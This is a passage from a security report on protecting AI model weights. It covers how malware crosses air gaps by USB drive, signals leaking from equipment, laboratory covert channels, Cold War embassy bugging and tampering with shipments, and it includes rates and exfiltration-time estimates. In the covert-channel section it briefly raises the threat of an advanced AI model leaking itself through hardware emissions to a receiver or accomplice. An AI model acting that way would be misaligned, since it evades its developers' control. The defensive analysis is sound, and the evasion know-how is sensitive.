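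Lynn replied that the worm "was tied to a foreign intelligence service" but refused to say which one or how he knew. He agreed that it wasn't a very capable threat and said this was his point, because even a weak attack had got through. His answer explains why the Pentagon was worried, but it is not evidence of who sent the worm. The crude code doesn't rule out an intelligence agency either, since agencies have good reason to use simple tools that look like ordinary crime when those tools work. Researchers have since linked Agent.btz to Turla, a hacking group widely associated with Russia, but some experts remain unconvinced.

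It is also unclear whether any secrets got out. Lynn wrote that data "could be transferred to servers under foreign control", not that it had been. An officer who took part in the clean-up told Shachtman that nobody could establish how much information the worm had collected or whether any of that information had got out.

The worm could copy itself from a drive to a computer and back onto a drive, so somebody who used the same drive on a classified machine and later on a connected one might have carried files out. No public evidence shows that this happened. *Wired* argued that a theft from the classified networks was unlikely because SIPRNet and its top-secret counterpart had almost no connection to the public internet, so the worm's owners couldn't have reached it there. That argument doesn't account for files leaving on drives.

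For the military, the incident therefore mostly meant extra work and disruption. It spent more than a year on the clean-up and could not confirm that it had lost any documents. An AI developer that found malware in an isolated cluster might have to stop training while it checked every machine, and its losses could be large even if the weights never left the cluster.

### Seventeen espionage tools

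The Slovak security company ESET (2021) reviewed and compared every publicly known set of malware built for air-gapped networks, 17 in all, spanning about 15 years. It drew on publications from more than ten organizations and some analysis of its own. Three of the 17 appear only in the leaked documents known as Vault 7, and ESET never found working copies of them.

ESET included only malware with an "offline, covert communication mechanism between an air-gapped system and the attacker". The mechanism could carry messages both ways or only carry data out. ESET found that all 17 tools that qualified were built to spy, moved data on USB drives and attacked Windows computers.

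The finding about spying is partly a result of how ESET chose its cases. Malware that enters a network, breaks something and never reports back wouldn't qualify, because it has no channel to the attacker. Stuxnet is on the list, but it also did some spying. SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage* reports that it collected information about Siemens engineering projects from the computers it infected. Such a list is therefore a poor guide to how common sabotage is.

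The finding about USB drives is more informative, because the definition would have allowed any hidden channel. ESET found no confirmed case in which attackers used the sound or radio channels that researchers have demonstrated in laboratories. However, attacks that use drives are easier to detect afterwards, because they leave files behind and a radio signal may not.

Most of the tools work roughly the same way. The attacker first infects a computer with internet access, for example through a malicious email attachment. The malware waits there until an employee plugs in a USB drive to move their own documents, then copies itself onto the drive. When the employee uses the drive on an isolated computer, the malware collects files and hides them on the drive. It sends them to the attacker when the drive is plugged back into the connected computer.

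A few tools involve no connected computer. ESET infers from this that the attackers had someone on site to prepare the drive, run the malware and bring the files out. These cases are close to ordinary insider spying.

About half of the 17 can only send data out, so their developers could not change which files the malware looked for once it was released. The others can also receive commands by USB drive, but most accept only a few, such as a command to steal files that match a pattern.

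Air gaps seem to keep most criminals out. According to ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group with air gap capable tools targets systems in Europe* (2024), only well-resourced, organized hacking groups had built tools for attacking air-gapped systems. SecurityWeek lists several groups that researchers have linked to such tools with high confidence, including Sednit, which Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, and the Equation Group, which many researchers link to the US National Security Agency. But criminals may have stayed away because they had easier ways to make money. If the most valuable AI models were available only behind air gaps, a criminal group might find the effort worthwhile.

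Model weights would strain the method, though not by much. The time it takes to steal a file through borrowed USB drives is

time = size / (free space per trip × trips per week).

In an invented example, an employee carries a drive with 50 gigabytes free across the gap and back twice a week. Moving a 1-terabyte model out would take 20 trips, or ten weeks. With a terabyte free on the drive, it would take one trip, although somebody might notice how long the copying took.

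### GoldenJackal and the delay before disclosure

Attackers kept using this route after ESET's study. GoldenJackal is a hacking group that targets governments and diplomats in Europe, the Middle East and South Asia. It attacked a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019, according to Cybersecurity Help's *GoldenJackal APT targets air-gapped systems in latest cyber espionage campaign*. One of the group's programs delivered others to isolated computers by USB drive, another gave the attackers control of infected machines, and a third collected files and sent them out.

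The group then built a second set of tools, which it used against a European government organization from 2022 to 2024, according to SecuriTricks' *Mind the (air) gap* (2024). The new tools divided the work among infected computers, so that some collected files, some passed on instructions and some sent the stolen material out. This presumably made the operation harder to understand from any one machine. ESET did not attribute the group to a particular country. The group built both sets in about five years, whereas the 17 sets in ESET's study took many groups about 15 years.

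ESET published its findings on GoldenJackal in 2024, five years after the embassy attack. Such delays are common. The oldest known tool, Sednit's USBStealer, dates from 2005, but researchers first described it publicly in 2014. Security companies usually learn about new malware from reports sent by antivirus software on customers' computers, and isolated computers don't send these reports. If the lag is still five to nine years, a tool first used in 2025 might not become public until the 2030s. A low number of publicly known attacks in a given year is therefore weak evidence that few took place.

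### What would have stopped these attacks

The defenses mentioned most often are control of USB drives, prompt software updates, and one-way data links. Some would have helped much more than others in these cases.

| Case | Control of USB drives | Prompt updates | One-way link inward, in place of drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2007 version | Little, if an agent installed it on equipment | Little | None, since sabotage only has to get in |
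| Stuxnet, 2009 version | Some, but contractors also brought laptops | Some, but several flaws had no fix | None, for the same reason |
| Agent.btz | Probably enough | Little | Could have closed the drives as a way out |
| GoldenJackal | Probably enough | Unclear | Could have closed the drives as a way out |

In a press release for its study, ESET (2021) recommends removing or disabling USB ports on isolated computers, or at least on those that don't need them. It also advises cleaning every drive before use and setting Windows to refuse to run programs from removable drives. These measures would have badly hampered the Agent.btz worm, which relied on a Windows feature that automatically started programs on a drive when somebody plugged it in. Administrators could have switched that feature off.

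More than three-quarters of the 17 tools used either that feature or malicious shortcut files, so a few settings and updates would have hindered most of them. The rest could still get in if a user opened an infected document or an insider ran the malware deliberately.

Updates would have helped less at Natanz. Microsoft did not fix the flaw that let Stuxnet spread from USB drives until August 2010, after the centrifuges had broken. It fixed another flaw, in Windows' printing software, in September 2010, even though a security magazine had published details in April 2009. The part of Stuxnet that took over the controllers used features that Siemens had deliberately built into its products, rather than programming mistakes, and software updates don't normally remove such features.

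Langner is scathing about people who responded to Stuxnet by recommending air gaps. Natanz had one, and the attackers got past it through people who were allowed inside. He thinks firewalls and one-way links are worth having but can't solve this problem, because contractors often plug their own laptops directly into the machines they work on.

An AI developer has one advantage over Natanz, because few of its employees ever need to put a USB drive into a server. It could physically block nearly all the ports without much complaint. Outside technicians who repair servers, update network equipment or adjust the cooling are harder to deal with, since they may need to connect a device to do the job. The developer could require them to use laptops that it owns and that never leave the site. This would take some time and money, and the developer would still have to check the technicians' software,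 because a clean laptop doesn't help if the vendor's file is already infected.

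## Signals that leak from equipment

Electronic equipment gives off radio waves, sound, light and heat. Some of these signals depend on the data the equipment is handling, so a spy with the right receiver can sometimes recover that data.

People often confuse two versions of this problem. Compromising emanations are signals that equipment gives off unprompted, so the spy only has to listen. A covert channel needs hostile software already on the machine to produce a signal on purpose. A developer that keeps all hostile software out has no covert channels to worry about, but its equipment still gives off emanations. (Hidden transmitters, like those Soviet agents built into typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow, are a separate problem.)

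### The wartime discovery

The US military learned about emanations by accident. During the Second World War, it encrypted teletypewriter messages with a Bell Telephone device called the 131-B2 mixer. According to *TEMPEST*, a 1972 internal NSA history declassified in 2007, a Bell researcher noticed in 1943 that each time the mixer stepped, a spike appeared on an oscilloscope (an instrument that displays electrical signals) in a distant part of the laboratory. He examined the spikes and found that he could read the message the mixer was encrypting.

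The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit such faint signals in the field, and asked for proof. Bell's engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet from a Signal Corps cipher center across the street. They recorded signals for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75 percent of the text.

Bell then built a mixer with shielding and filters, but the Signal Corps rejected it. The casing trapped heat, made repairs difficult and blocked access to the controls, and the Army would have had to send its existing machines back for rebuilding. The Signal Corps instead advised commanders to control an area about 100 feet in diameter around their communications centers. Taken literally, that put the boundary 50 feet from the middle, and Bell's engineers had read the traffic from well beyond that distance.

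After the war the people who knew about the problem went home, and the military dispersed or destroyed the files. The CIA rediscovered the problem in 1951, when it read text from the same type of mixer about a quarter of a mile down the signal line. Filters worked fairly well against signals traveling along wires but did nothing about those traveling through the air. NSA's predecessor therefore ordered signals intelligence stations to either control 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teletypewriters at once so that their signals would mix, or get a waiver. Officials chose 200 feet because they thought it was the largest zone most stations could manage. They had no hard evidence that interception was impractical beyond it.

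The government's engineers then examined every other cipher machine, and everything they tested radiated. Some signals traveled half a mile or more through the air, or over a mile along power lines, telephone lines or water pipes. Sound also leaked information. A sheet of paper between a keyboard and a microphone usually spoiled the recording, but soundproofing tiles made recordings from a microphone inside the room clearer by reducing echoes.

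Other countries seem to have known about this. In 1954 the Soviet Union published limits on radio interference that were much stricter for teletypewriters than for industrial motors, although teletypewriters produced much less of it. In 1962 an American officer in Japan found a concealed antenna about 100 feet from his cipher center, under the eaves of a hospital that the Japanese government controlled. It vanished before anybody could examine it. Varick Street showed that reading messages this way was possible, and these clues are suggestive, but the declassified parts of the history don't identify any message that a foreign service read this way.

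### From screens to AI chips

The subject stayed secret until 1985, when Wim van Eck published the first unclassified paper on it. He described how to reproduce the picture on a cathode-ray screen from a distance by capturing its emissions with a special antenna, according to EE World's *What are the three levels of TEMPEST testing?*

Digital video is harder to read. TechRadar's *Researchers found yet another way our tech is betraying us* describes DeepTempest, an AI system that Federico Larroca developed at the University of the Republic in Uruguay to reconstruct text from the radiation of an HDMI video cable. Even with the receiver right next to the cable, where a spy could look at the screen instead, it gets about 30 percent of the characters wrong, though a person can still follow much of the text.

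In March 2026 the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2026) released a letter asking for an official investigation of these risks, along with a memo from the US Congressional Research Service. The memo says that the equipment an attacker needs is easy to buy, but that much less is known about the skill required or how well laboratory results carry over to real buildings. It also says that attackers rarely need emanations, because ordinary hacking usually gives them the data directly. An air gap takes away that easier option, which gives attackers more reason to use emanations.

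Researchers have recently begun studying leaks from the chips that run AI models. *Cómo los hackers pueden infiltrarse en servidores de IA con una antena* (Piacente, 2026) describes ModelSpy, a technique that a team from China, Singapore and South Korea tested on five Nvidia graphics processors. ModelSpy identified two basic features of a model's design with 97.6 and 94 percent accuracy, using an antenna normally placed one meter away. It still worked at five meters. Through glass, wood and concrete, its accuracy fell only to 90.1 and 85.7 percent.

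Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* compares this to walking out of the building with the model's blueprint. The comparison is fair if "blueprint" means how the layers are arranged. ModelSpy doesn't recover the weights, so a thief would still have to train the model. But the design could be one of the "algorithmic secrets" that Thiergart considers harder to protect than weights.

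*Kraken* (2026) targets the model's weights, using a probe held close to the chip. Its analysis of attacking a large language model from a distance is only exploratory. Someone who can get a probe that close to a chip in a guarded data center probably has easier ways to steal the model, so the result is more a warning about where the research is heading than a practical threat today.

### Keeping the signals in

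The simplest defense is distance. In open air, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver twice as far away gets a quarter of the power. EE World lists three levels of protection for equipment, which assume an attacker 1, 20 or 100 meters away. The detailed test requirements are classified.

Shielding puts a conductive barrier around the equipment or the room. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of proposed requirements for AI developers, applies it to the weight enclave, a small isolated zone that holds the systems with direct access to model weights. Systems there that process the models it covers must sit in racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. A reduction of D decibels divides a signal's power by

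10^(D/10),

so 100 decibels divides it by ten billion. Since range in open air grows with the square root of power, the range shrinks by a factor of 100,000. A signal that a receiver could pick up 200 meters away would, in theory, reach only 2 millimeters.

Real racks won't do this well unless somebody maintains them carefully, because a badly fitting door or an unfiltered cable lets signals escape. They also have the same problem that made Bell's mixer impractical, since AI chips produce a lot of heat and technicians need access to them.

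Filters on power and signal lines stop data from leaving along the wires, which shielding alone doesn't do. A signal can also jump from a sensitive computer to a nearby telephone line or water pipe and follow it out of the building, so designers keep such computers away from lines and pipes. The SCIF rules on telephones, pipes and cabling exist partly for this reason.

Masking, the idea behind the ten teletypewriters, hides one machine's signals among those of many others. The Congressional Research Service memo notes that cloud data centers get some masking as a side benefit of running many computers, and that they also tend to be physically distant and hardened. A researcher's office with one computer and one screen may therefore be an easier target than the data center it connects to.

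Encryption can also help, because a spy who picks up encrypted data can't read it without the key. But a computer normally has to decrypt a model's weights to run the model. Computing on data that stays encrypted is possible, but it takes a lot more computation.

### Covert channels in the laboratory

Much of the academic work on covert channels comes from Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel. *COVID-bit* (Guri, 2022), for example, describes how a computer can send up to 1,000 bits per second by radio to a phone or laptop with a one-dollar antenna. The signal carries two meters or more. The attacker must first get malware onto the isolated computer and then have an insider or visitor bring a receiver close to it, or hide one nearby.

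The most striking recent result is *TrojPix*, from Shandong University. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues made a video cable transmit at up to 8.1 million bits per second and picked up its signals as far as 208 meters away. The Hacker News' *New TrojPix Attack Leaks Data From Air-Gapped Systems via Video Cable Emissions* (2026) notes that they measured speed and range separately, so the channel is presumably slower at long range.

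The table compares these channels with others, using figures from Zhang and colleagues' survey, a survey in *LED-it-GO* (2017), and *SPECTER* (2026). All the figures are for attacks in which hostile software is already running on the isolated computer.

| Medium | Reported distance | Reported rate | What else the experiment assumed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.4 m | 1 to 8 bits per hour | A second isolated computer right beside the first | *LED-it-GO* |
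| USB power | Device plugged in | 0.2 to 1 bit per second | A phone or other device that responds to changes in power | *SPECTER* |
| Ultrasound | 19.7 m | 20 bits per second | Laptops with speakers and microphones | Zhang and colleagues |
| Magnetic field | 1 m | 40 bits per second | A magnetic sensor nearby | Zhang and colleagues |
| Power line | 2 m | 1,000 bits per second | A way to measure signals on the line | Zhang and colleagues |
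| Low-frequency radio | 2 m or more | Up to 1,000 bits per second | A phone or laptop with a small antenna | Guri |
| Light | Line of sight | Up to 4,000 bits per second | A clear view of the hard drive's indicator light | *LED-it-GO* |
| Radio from memory | 3 m | 300,000 bits per second | A radio receiver nearby | Zhang and colleagues |
| Radio from a video cable | Up to 208 m | Up to 8.1 million bits per second | A connected monitor that stays on, and radio equipment outside | Zhang and colleagues |

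These figures are mostly best cases, and they sometimes differ between surveys. For one radio channel, *LED-it-GO* lists 4,800 bits per second, while Zhang and colleagues list 640.

Many of the assumptions would fail in a well-run SCIF, where visitors generally can't bring a phone and guards control the surrounding area. Some channels are also easy to notice. The USB power channel in *SPECTER* can set off notifications or interrupt the attached device, and TrojPix stops transmitting as soon as someone moves the mouse. Radio shielding helps against most of the faster channels because it weakens signals whether or not malware caused them. But Guri cites experiments in which magnetic fields carried data out of a shielded enclosure to a nearby sensor.

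Covert channels are also getting faster. The fastest channel in the 2017 survey carried 4,800 bits per second, and TrojPix is nearly 1,700 times faster. A developer that relies on these channels being slow should probably recheck their speeds every few years.

For AI developers, the hostile software might be the model itself. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* warns that an advanced model could use its hardware's emissions to communicate covertly. Nobody would need to smuggle the model past the air gap, because the developer would have installed it inside. The model would still need a receiver within range, so it would have to find an accomplice or a device that happened to pick up the signal.

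### A key and a whole model

At 1,000 bits per second, leaking the 1-terabyte example model would take about 254 years, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second. Even slow channels could leak a key in a practical amount of time. It would take between 4 and 21 minutes through USB power, and about 32 hours through heat at its fastest.

Covert channels therefore mainly threaten keys, passwords and other short secrets. The two fastest in the table are partial exceptions. Sending out the model would take about ten months at 300,000 bits per second and about 11 days at TrojPix's peak rate. But the slower of the two needs a receiver within about three meters for those ten months. TrojPix needs a monitor, which data-center servers usually don't have, and would take longer than 11 days if anyone used the computer during the transfer. A developer can largely avoid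 the TrojPix problem by keeping complete copies of the weights off any machine with a screen. That is a real restriction for companies where, as Thiergart said, some researchers have kept weights on their laptops.

Emanations can also reveal keys without malware. According to the NSA history, losing the daily cipher keys was the worst thing that could happen to communications security, because one key could expose far more than a single intercepted message.

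A leaked key matters more if the thief has already copied the encrypted weights, for instance from a stolen backup drive or by tapping a cable between two sites, because he can then decrypt them and run the model. The covert channel has to carry only the 256-bit key, rather than the 8 trillion bits of the weights. A key that a developer uses to sign software updates could be as valuable to a saboteur, who could use it to make a hostile update look genuine.

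A stolen key is much less useful if it only opens a computer that the thief can't reach. Changing keys often also helps protect data that the thief copies later, but not files he has already copied, which stay encrypted with the old key. Hardware that uses keys without releasing them to ordinary software would be a better defense against malware, although it leaks signals of its own.

### Whether anyone has used a covert channel

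All 17 sets of malware in ESET's 2021 study used USB drives. ESET mentioned "alleged sightings" of attacks that used physical covert channels, but said that nobody had publicly disclosed a peer-reviewed analysis of one. It advised defenders to deal with the methods known malware uses before worrying about the others.

None of the later cases described here clearly contradicts that finding. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that GoldenJackal also used USB drives. TrojPix and *SPECTER*, both from 2026, are research demonstrations. These cases alone can't rule out that such an attack has come to light since 2021.

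The obvious reply is that an attack of this kind might never be noticed, or that a government that noticed it would keep quiet. If N attacks took place and each had a probability p of becoming public, the chance that none became public is

(1 − p)^N.

A lack of publicly known attacks is weak evidence that none happened, unless such attacks are reasonably easy to discover. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there were ten attacks and each had a 5 percent chance of becoming public. The chance that none became public would be about 60 percent. If each had a 50 percent chance of becoming public, it would be about 0.1 percent.

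Public reports probably miss spying that only listens to emanations, because it leaves nothing on the computer. The Congressional Research Service memo gives this as a reason why an intelligence service might prefer the method. Covert channels are easier to discover because they need malware on the isolated machine. Researchers found 17 sets of malware that used USB drives, and the code for a covert channel would sit on the same kinds of computers. If attackers had used both methods equally often, researchers should have found some covert channels too, unless the attackers who used them were much better at hiding their software. Covert channels are therefore probably rarer in practice than USB drives, at least up to 2021.

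ESET's advice to start with USB drives makes sense for a developer securing an existing building. A developer designing a new weight enclave has more reason to consider shielding early, because it may be much harder to add once the racks, cooling and cables are in place.

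## Bugs in diplomatic buildings during the Cold War

A spy can plant a device that transmits signals instead of waiting for equipment to leak them. The Soviet Union did this to US diplomats in Moscow for decades, and American agencies later published detailed histories of what they found. As a result, embassies probably provide the longest public record of a state attacking guarded rooms. In the best-documented cases, bugs were hidden in a gift, a batch of typewriters and an entire building.

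### The carving in the ambassador's residence

On August 4, 1945, Soviet schoolchildren gave the US ambassador, Averell Harriman, a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States. It hung in the ambassador's Moscow residence, Spaso House, until 1952, when a security officer found a microphone inside.

The device had no battery or wires. NSA's *Cold War* (2021), a museum exhibit, explains that the Soviets aimed radio waves at it from a van parked outside. Voices in the room moved a diaphragm inside a small cavity, which changed the radio signal, and the Soviets recovered the conversation from those changes. When the radio waves were off, the bug was almost impossible to detect. It also contained no iron, so metal detectors missed it.

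The first clue came in the fall of 1951, when a British officer listening to a radio receiver happened to hear two British diplomats talking in another room of their embassy. An American officer had a similar experience at the US embassy, but inspectors found nothing. According to the State Department's *History of the Bureau of Diplomatic Security* (2011), a technical officer named Joseph Bezjian suspected that the Soviets removed their bugs whenever an inspection team was due. In September 1952 he had his equipment shipped separately and posed as a house guest for three days. The new ambassador, George Kennan, then read aloud from a despatch that the department had already published, while Bezjian followed the signal to the carving.

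Seven years passed between the gift and the discovery, but the CIA says the bug exposed six years of conversations. The carving may not have been hung immediately, since NSA's *"The Thing" and I* describes its journey to the residence as roundabout. Nobody knows how much the Soviets learned. Bezjian also found a second, larger cavity in the carving, which the FBI later determined had once held an older, battery-powered bug, so somebody had apparently upgraded the device.

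President Truman ordered the Naval Research Laboratory to develop equipment that could detect such bugs. Embassy staff were slower to change their habits. When Soviet workers renovated the top two floors of the embassy in early 1953, Americans watched them by day but posted no guard at night. The next ambassador, Charles Bohlen, admitted that the embassy had gone without a night guard out of "carelessness and to save money".

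### Sixteen typewriters

In 1983, a friendly government told the United States about an advanced Soviet bug it had found in equipment at one of its own embassies. NSA responded with Project GUNMAN, a plan to replace almost everything in the US embassy in Moscow that plugged into a wall and to examine the old equipment in the United States. President Reagan approved it in February 1984. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), by a senior NSA historian, describes the project using internal records and interviews.

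NSA first had to make sure the Soviets couldn't bug the replacements. Its staff x-rayed and dismantled each new item and recorded what it looked like, so they could recheck it later. They coated components with a material that would reveal tampering, and sealed equipment in plastic bags that the Soviets couldn't copy. The staples on the crates had microscopic markings. Cleared couriers flew with the shipment to Germany, where Americans guarded it until it went on to Moscow. About 10 tons of equipment went into the embassy and 11 tons came out, mostly carried by hand, because the Soviets switched off the elevator after the first day.

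About 25 people then searched the old equipment. On July 23, 1984, a technician noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter. He x-rayed the whole machine and found a bug inside a metal bar that looked solid. It sensed the movement of the typewriter's parts, determined roughly which character the typist struck, and transmitted the results in short radio bursts. The technician said he found it by luck, after looking at so many x-rays that he could easily have missed it.

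The embassy needed 250 replacement Selectrics, but NSA could get only 50, so it used them in the most sensitive areas. Six of the 44 typewriters it brought back to the US had bugs. Inspectors later found seven more bugged typewriters in Moscow and three at the US consulate in Leningrad, for a total of 16. If the embassy had about 250 typewriters in all, about 14 percent of those NSA took had bugs, compared with about 3 percent of the rest. The difference may mean the Soviets had some idea where a typewriter would end up, but the numbers are small, and sensitive offices may have received new machines more often.

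The operation lasted about eight years. The first bugged typewriter was shipped to Moscow in October 1976, but nine of the 13 found there were shipped in 1982 or 1984. Judging by the shipping dates, the bugged machines in Moscow had been there for an average of a little over three years when NSA found the first one. The Soviets kept improving the design, and NSA identified five generations of the bug.

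Earlier inspections had missed them for several reasons. In 1978 inspectors found an antenna in the embassy's chimney, but nobody could work out what it was for. A technician examined typewriters the same year. He assumed that a bug would alter the power supply, so he x-rayed only the motor and a few electrical parts. The early bugs ran on batteries and left those parts alone. (Maneki also lists one mains-powered bug shipped in November 1977, so he might have found that one if he had picked the right machine.)

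Searching for radio signals didn't help either. Much of the inspectors' equipment dated from the 1950s and couldn't register such short bursts. The Soviets could switch the bugs off by remote control while inspectors were nearby, and they hid the transmissions among those of local television stations. One hint was that the Soviets' rules forbade their own staff to type classified documents on electric typewriters.

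The Soviets most likely installed the bugs while their customs officials had the typewriters. NSA's engineers estimated that a skilled technician needed half an hour per machine. Nothing indicated that any American had helped. The FBI tried to find out who had used the bugged typewriters and where, but the State Department routinely destroyed the relevant records every two years. As a result, the United States couldn't establish which secrets it had lost.

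### The new embassy building

Under a 1972 agreement, the Soviet Union was to build the foundation and structure of a new US embassy in Moscow, using its own materials. The only work the United States would do entirely by itself was the interior finishing of the top four floors, according to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *About the Embassy*. Construction began in 1979. American officials saw the first signs of bugging in 1980 and confirmed them by 1983, but let the work continue.

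On August 17, 1985, the United States locked Soviet workers out of its new embassy building in Moscow without warning. The building was about 65 percent complete. One congressman called it an eight-story microphone. Builders had turned steel bars in the concrete pillars into antennas, changed the design of the roof and put objects into the concrete.

Replacing the workers with Americans was difficult. The State Department history reports that 19 of the 42 contractors the department hired lacked the required security clearances. One of them supplied 16 workers and had to send seven home because they lacked clearances.

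After officials had argued for years about what to do with the building, Reagan decided in October 1988 to demolish it. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Decides to Raze Bugged Moscow Offices* reports that his administration considered building soundproof rooms inside the existing ones, or tearing down only part of the building, but rejected both as less secure than starting again. *Time* magazine put the building's value at $22 million.

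Replacing it would have cost about 12 times as much. GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990), by the auditors who work for Congress, gives the State Department's estimate as $270 million, most of it for security. The auditors calculated that delays and inflation had already added about $13 million. The alternatives ranged from $222 million to $336 million:

- tearing the building down to the fourth floor and rebuilding from there;
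- putting up a new office building elsewhere and turning the old one into apartments;
- building a secure annex elsewhere and using the old structure for unclassified work.

Congress did not fund the full replacement for 1991. In March of that year the State Department proposed a plan it called a "top hat", which would remove the top floor and add three secure ones. Only American workers would build the new floors, with American materials (Los Angeles Times, 1991). The United States eventually kept the lower floors and rebuilt the upper part with shielding. According to the State Department history, it first tore the building down to the base of the fifth floor, removing more than the 1991 plan called for.

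The whole complex, which included more than the office building, was over budget before rebuilding began. GAO's *Overseas Construction* (1987) says the State Department originally expected to spend $75 million to $100 million. By 1987 Congress had appropriated $192 million, partly because of security upgrades and partly because Soviet materials were poor and the work was slow. None of these figures is the final cost of the rebuilt embassy.

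As the Soviet Union was collapsing, Vadim Bakatin, the head of the KGB, told the American ambassador, Robert Strauss, where the bugs were in the new American embassy in Moscow. Bakatin hoped that the United States could now finish the building and move in. Strauss thought he was sincere, but the KGB's list could not prove that the building was clean, and Strauss still wouldn't use it. In a conversation recounted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House*, he said people would believe that Bakatin had "given me three-fourths of [the bugs] and kept [one]-fourth back".

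### The rules that followed

In all of these cases, the Soviets had unsupervised access to the object before the Americans began to rely on it. Inspectors then looked for the kinds of bugs they already knew about. They found the bug in the carving only after someone overheard voices on a radio, and the bugs in the typewriters only after a friendly government warned them. Without those leads, both operations might have gone on for years. There may well have been other operations that were never discovered.

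The United States introduced several measures in response, mostly between 1985 and 1988.

| Weakness | Example | Later measure |
|---|---|---|
| Local workers | Soviet builders put objects into the concrete | A security manager, cleared American guards and Navy construction specialists at each overseas building project |
| Local materials | Steel bars that served as antennas | Secure transport for all building materials and furniture, from 1987 |
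| Unguarded shipments | Typewriters that passed through Soviet customs | A State Department center that inspects and packs office equipment before it goes abroad, from 1988 |
| Inspectors who looked only for known bugs | X-rays of a typewriter's power supply but not its keyboard | Wider use of tamper-revealing seals and labels, which show that somebody has opened an item even if nobody knows what to look for |

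The last of these seems the most useful against a new kind of bug, because it doesn't depend on guessing the attacker's design. But seals only work if people use them properly. In 1984 an NSA chemist visiting a Navy ship asked the officer in charge of its encryption keys how he stored them. The officer had emptied the tamper-proof canister, and he said the plastic bags it came in were excellent for fish bait.

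Guarding shipments also takes a lot of work. The State Department estimated that the weight of its escorted diplomatic pouches had grown 29-fold since 1947 and would soon reach 4.5 million pounds a year. Couriers sometimes had to watch 16 full baggage carts in a crowded terminal. By 1985, 40 countries had restricted incoming pouches, partly because they were suspicious of what the larger ones contained. The 1987 rule added furniture and building supplies to the load.

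### How far an AI data center resembles an embassy

An AI data center has some of the weaknesses of the Moscow building. It can take thousands of workers to build, and a spy agency needs to recruit or place only one of them. Many of its components come from abroad, and somebody could alter them in transit. Its address doesn't change, so an attacker can study the site for years and rent a room or park a van nearby. A developer that wanted only cleared workers would probably struggle to find enough of them, as the State Department did for a single building, and the developer couldn't grant clearances itself.

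A data center in the developer's own country is much easier to protect in other ways. In Moscow the attackers ran the customs service and employed the builders. They also controlled the electricity and used that control, which forced NSA's staff to take the stairs. A foreign spy in the United States has to work in secret and risks arrest. The developer can also buy ordinary materials such as concrete and steel at short notice from suppliers it chooses, which gives an attacker little time to tamper with them. A developer that builds abroad loses some of these advantages, especially if the host government wants the model.

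The lessons from Moscow apply more directly to a developer's offices than to its server halls, because the embassy bugs were good at catching short, valuable secrets. The typewriter bug used four bits for each character, so at five characters a second it would have sent about 20 bits per second. Moving the 1-terabyte example model at that rate would take about 12,700 years. Neither this bug nor the carving would be much use for stealing weights, but both would work about as well on AI researchers as they did on diplomats. They could catch a researcher explaining a new training method in a meeting or typing up notes about it.

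Inspecting the servers would be easier than inspecting the embassy's equipment in one respect. NSA found that its diagrams often didn't match the machines that the embassy actually had, whereas a data center contains thousands of nearly identical servers that technicians can compare with a known good one. The difficulty is the number of servers. If inspectors take apart a random fraction f of them, and k contain bugs, the chance of finding at least one bug is roughly

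1 − (1 − f)^k.

If ten of a data center's 100,000 servers are bugged and inspectors take apart 1,000, they have only about a 10 percent chance of finding a bugged one. Sealing equipment before it travels and guarding the shipments would probably achieve more than searching the equipment after it arrives.

The Moscow building also shows why it is hard to build the capability for isolation now and switch it on later. A developer can put off some measures, such as restricting staff access or disconnecting a network, until a model turns out to be dangerous, but it can't go back and supervise the workers who poured the concrete. If the facility is meant to withstand a determined state one day, it needs guards and inspectors from the start of construction, years before anyone knows whether the protection will be needed.

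## Hardware altered before delivery

An air gap can't prevent tampering with the servers and switches an owner buys from others before they arrive, because it only controls what crosses the network's boundary once the network exists. If a spy alters a device before delivery, as the Soviets did with typewriters bound for the US embassy in Moscow, the victim's own staff will carry it past the guards and plug it in.

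An implant is a part or program that somebody secretly adds to equipment. It gives an attacker a way into a system and a means of acting there. As with other attacks, he normally needs a way to get data out only if he wants to steal it rather than do damage. A spy who rigs an encryption machine can steal data without one, because the machine's owner sends out the secrets himself, in a code the spy can break.

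### Intercepting a shipment

Interdiction means intercepting equipment on its way to the buyer in order to alter it. The best-known evidence comes from internal NSA documents that Edward Snowden leaked and journalists published in 2014. They describe NSA staff opening shipments of network equipment, adding implants and sending the boxes on. The documents are strong evidence that the agency used the method, since its own employees wrote them, but much weaker evidence of how often it worked or whether it ever got the agency into an air-gapped network.

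US authorities have also hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers taking restricted chips to China. Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025) carries the original Reuters report, which relies on two people with direct knowledge of the practice and five others in the server trade. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. Dell said it was not aware of any such government program. US officials used the technique as early as 1985, when customs officers intercepted a crate from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and put a tracker on it, according to a court decision that Reuters reviewed.

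Anyone who can hide a tracker inside a server can probably hide something more harmful there, although recipients sometimes found the trackers. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly searched servers for trackers, and another person had seen videos of resellers removing them. One alleged smuggler told another to look carefully for a tracker, according to an affidavit in a US criminal case. Nobody knows how many trackers the resellers missed. Trackers are easier to find than some implants because they have to transmit and some are as big as a smartphone.

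American agents could also act legally, with a warrant or administrative approval, and sometimes with the shipper's consent. A foreign intelligence service would have to bribe or infiltrate a freight company to do the same inside the United States, though it might have similar legal powers over cargo passing through its own country.

### Controlling the manufacturer

A spy agency that controls the manufacturer can alter every unit at the factory, which is faster than altering boxes one at a time. The CIA did roughly this with Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a *Washington Post* investigation carried by the Daily Herald, reports that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million. The CIA bought out the Germans in the 1990s and continued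 the operation until 2018.

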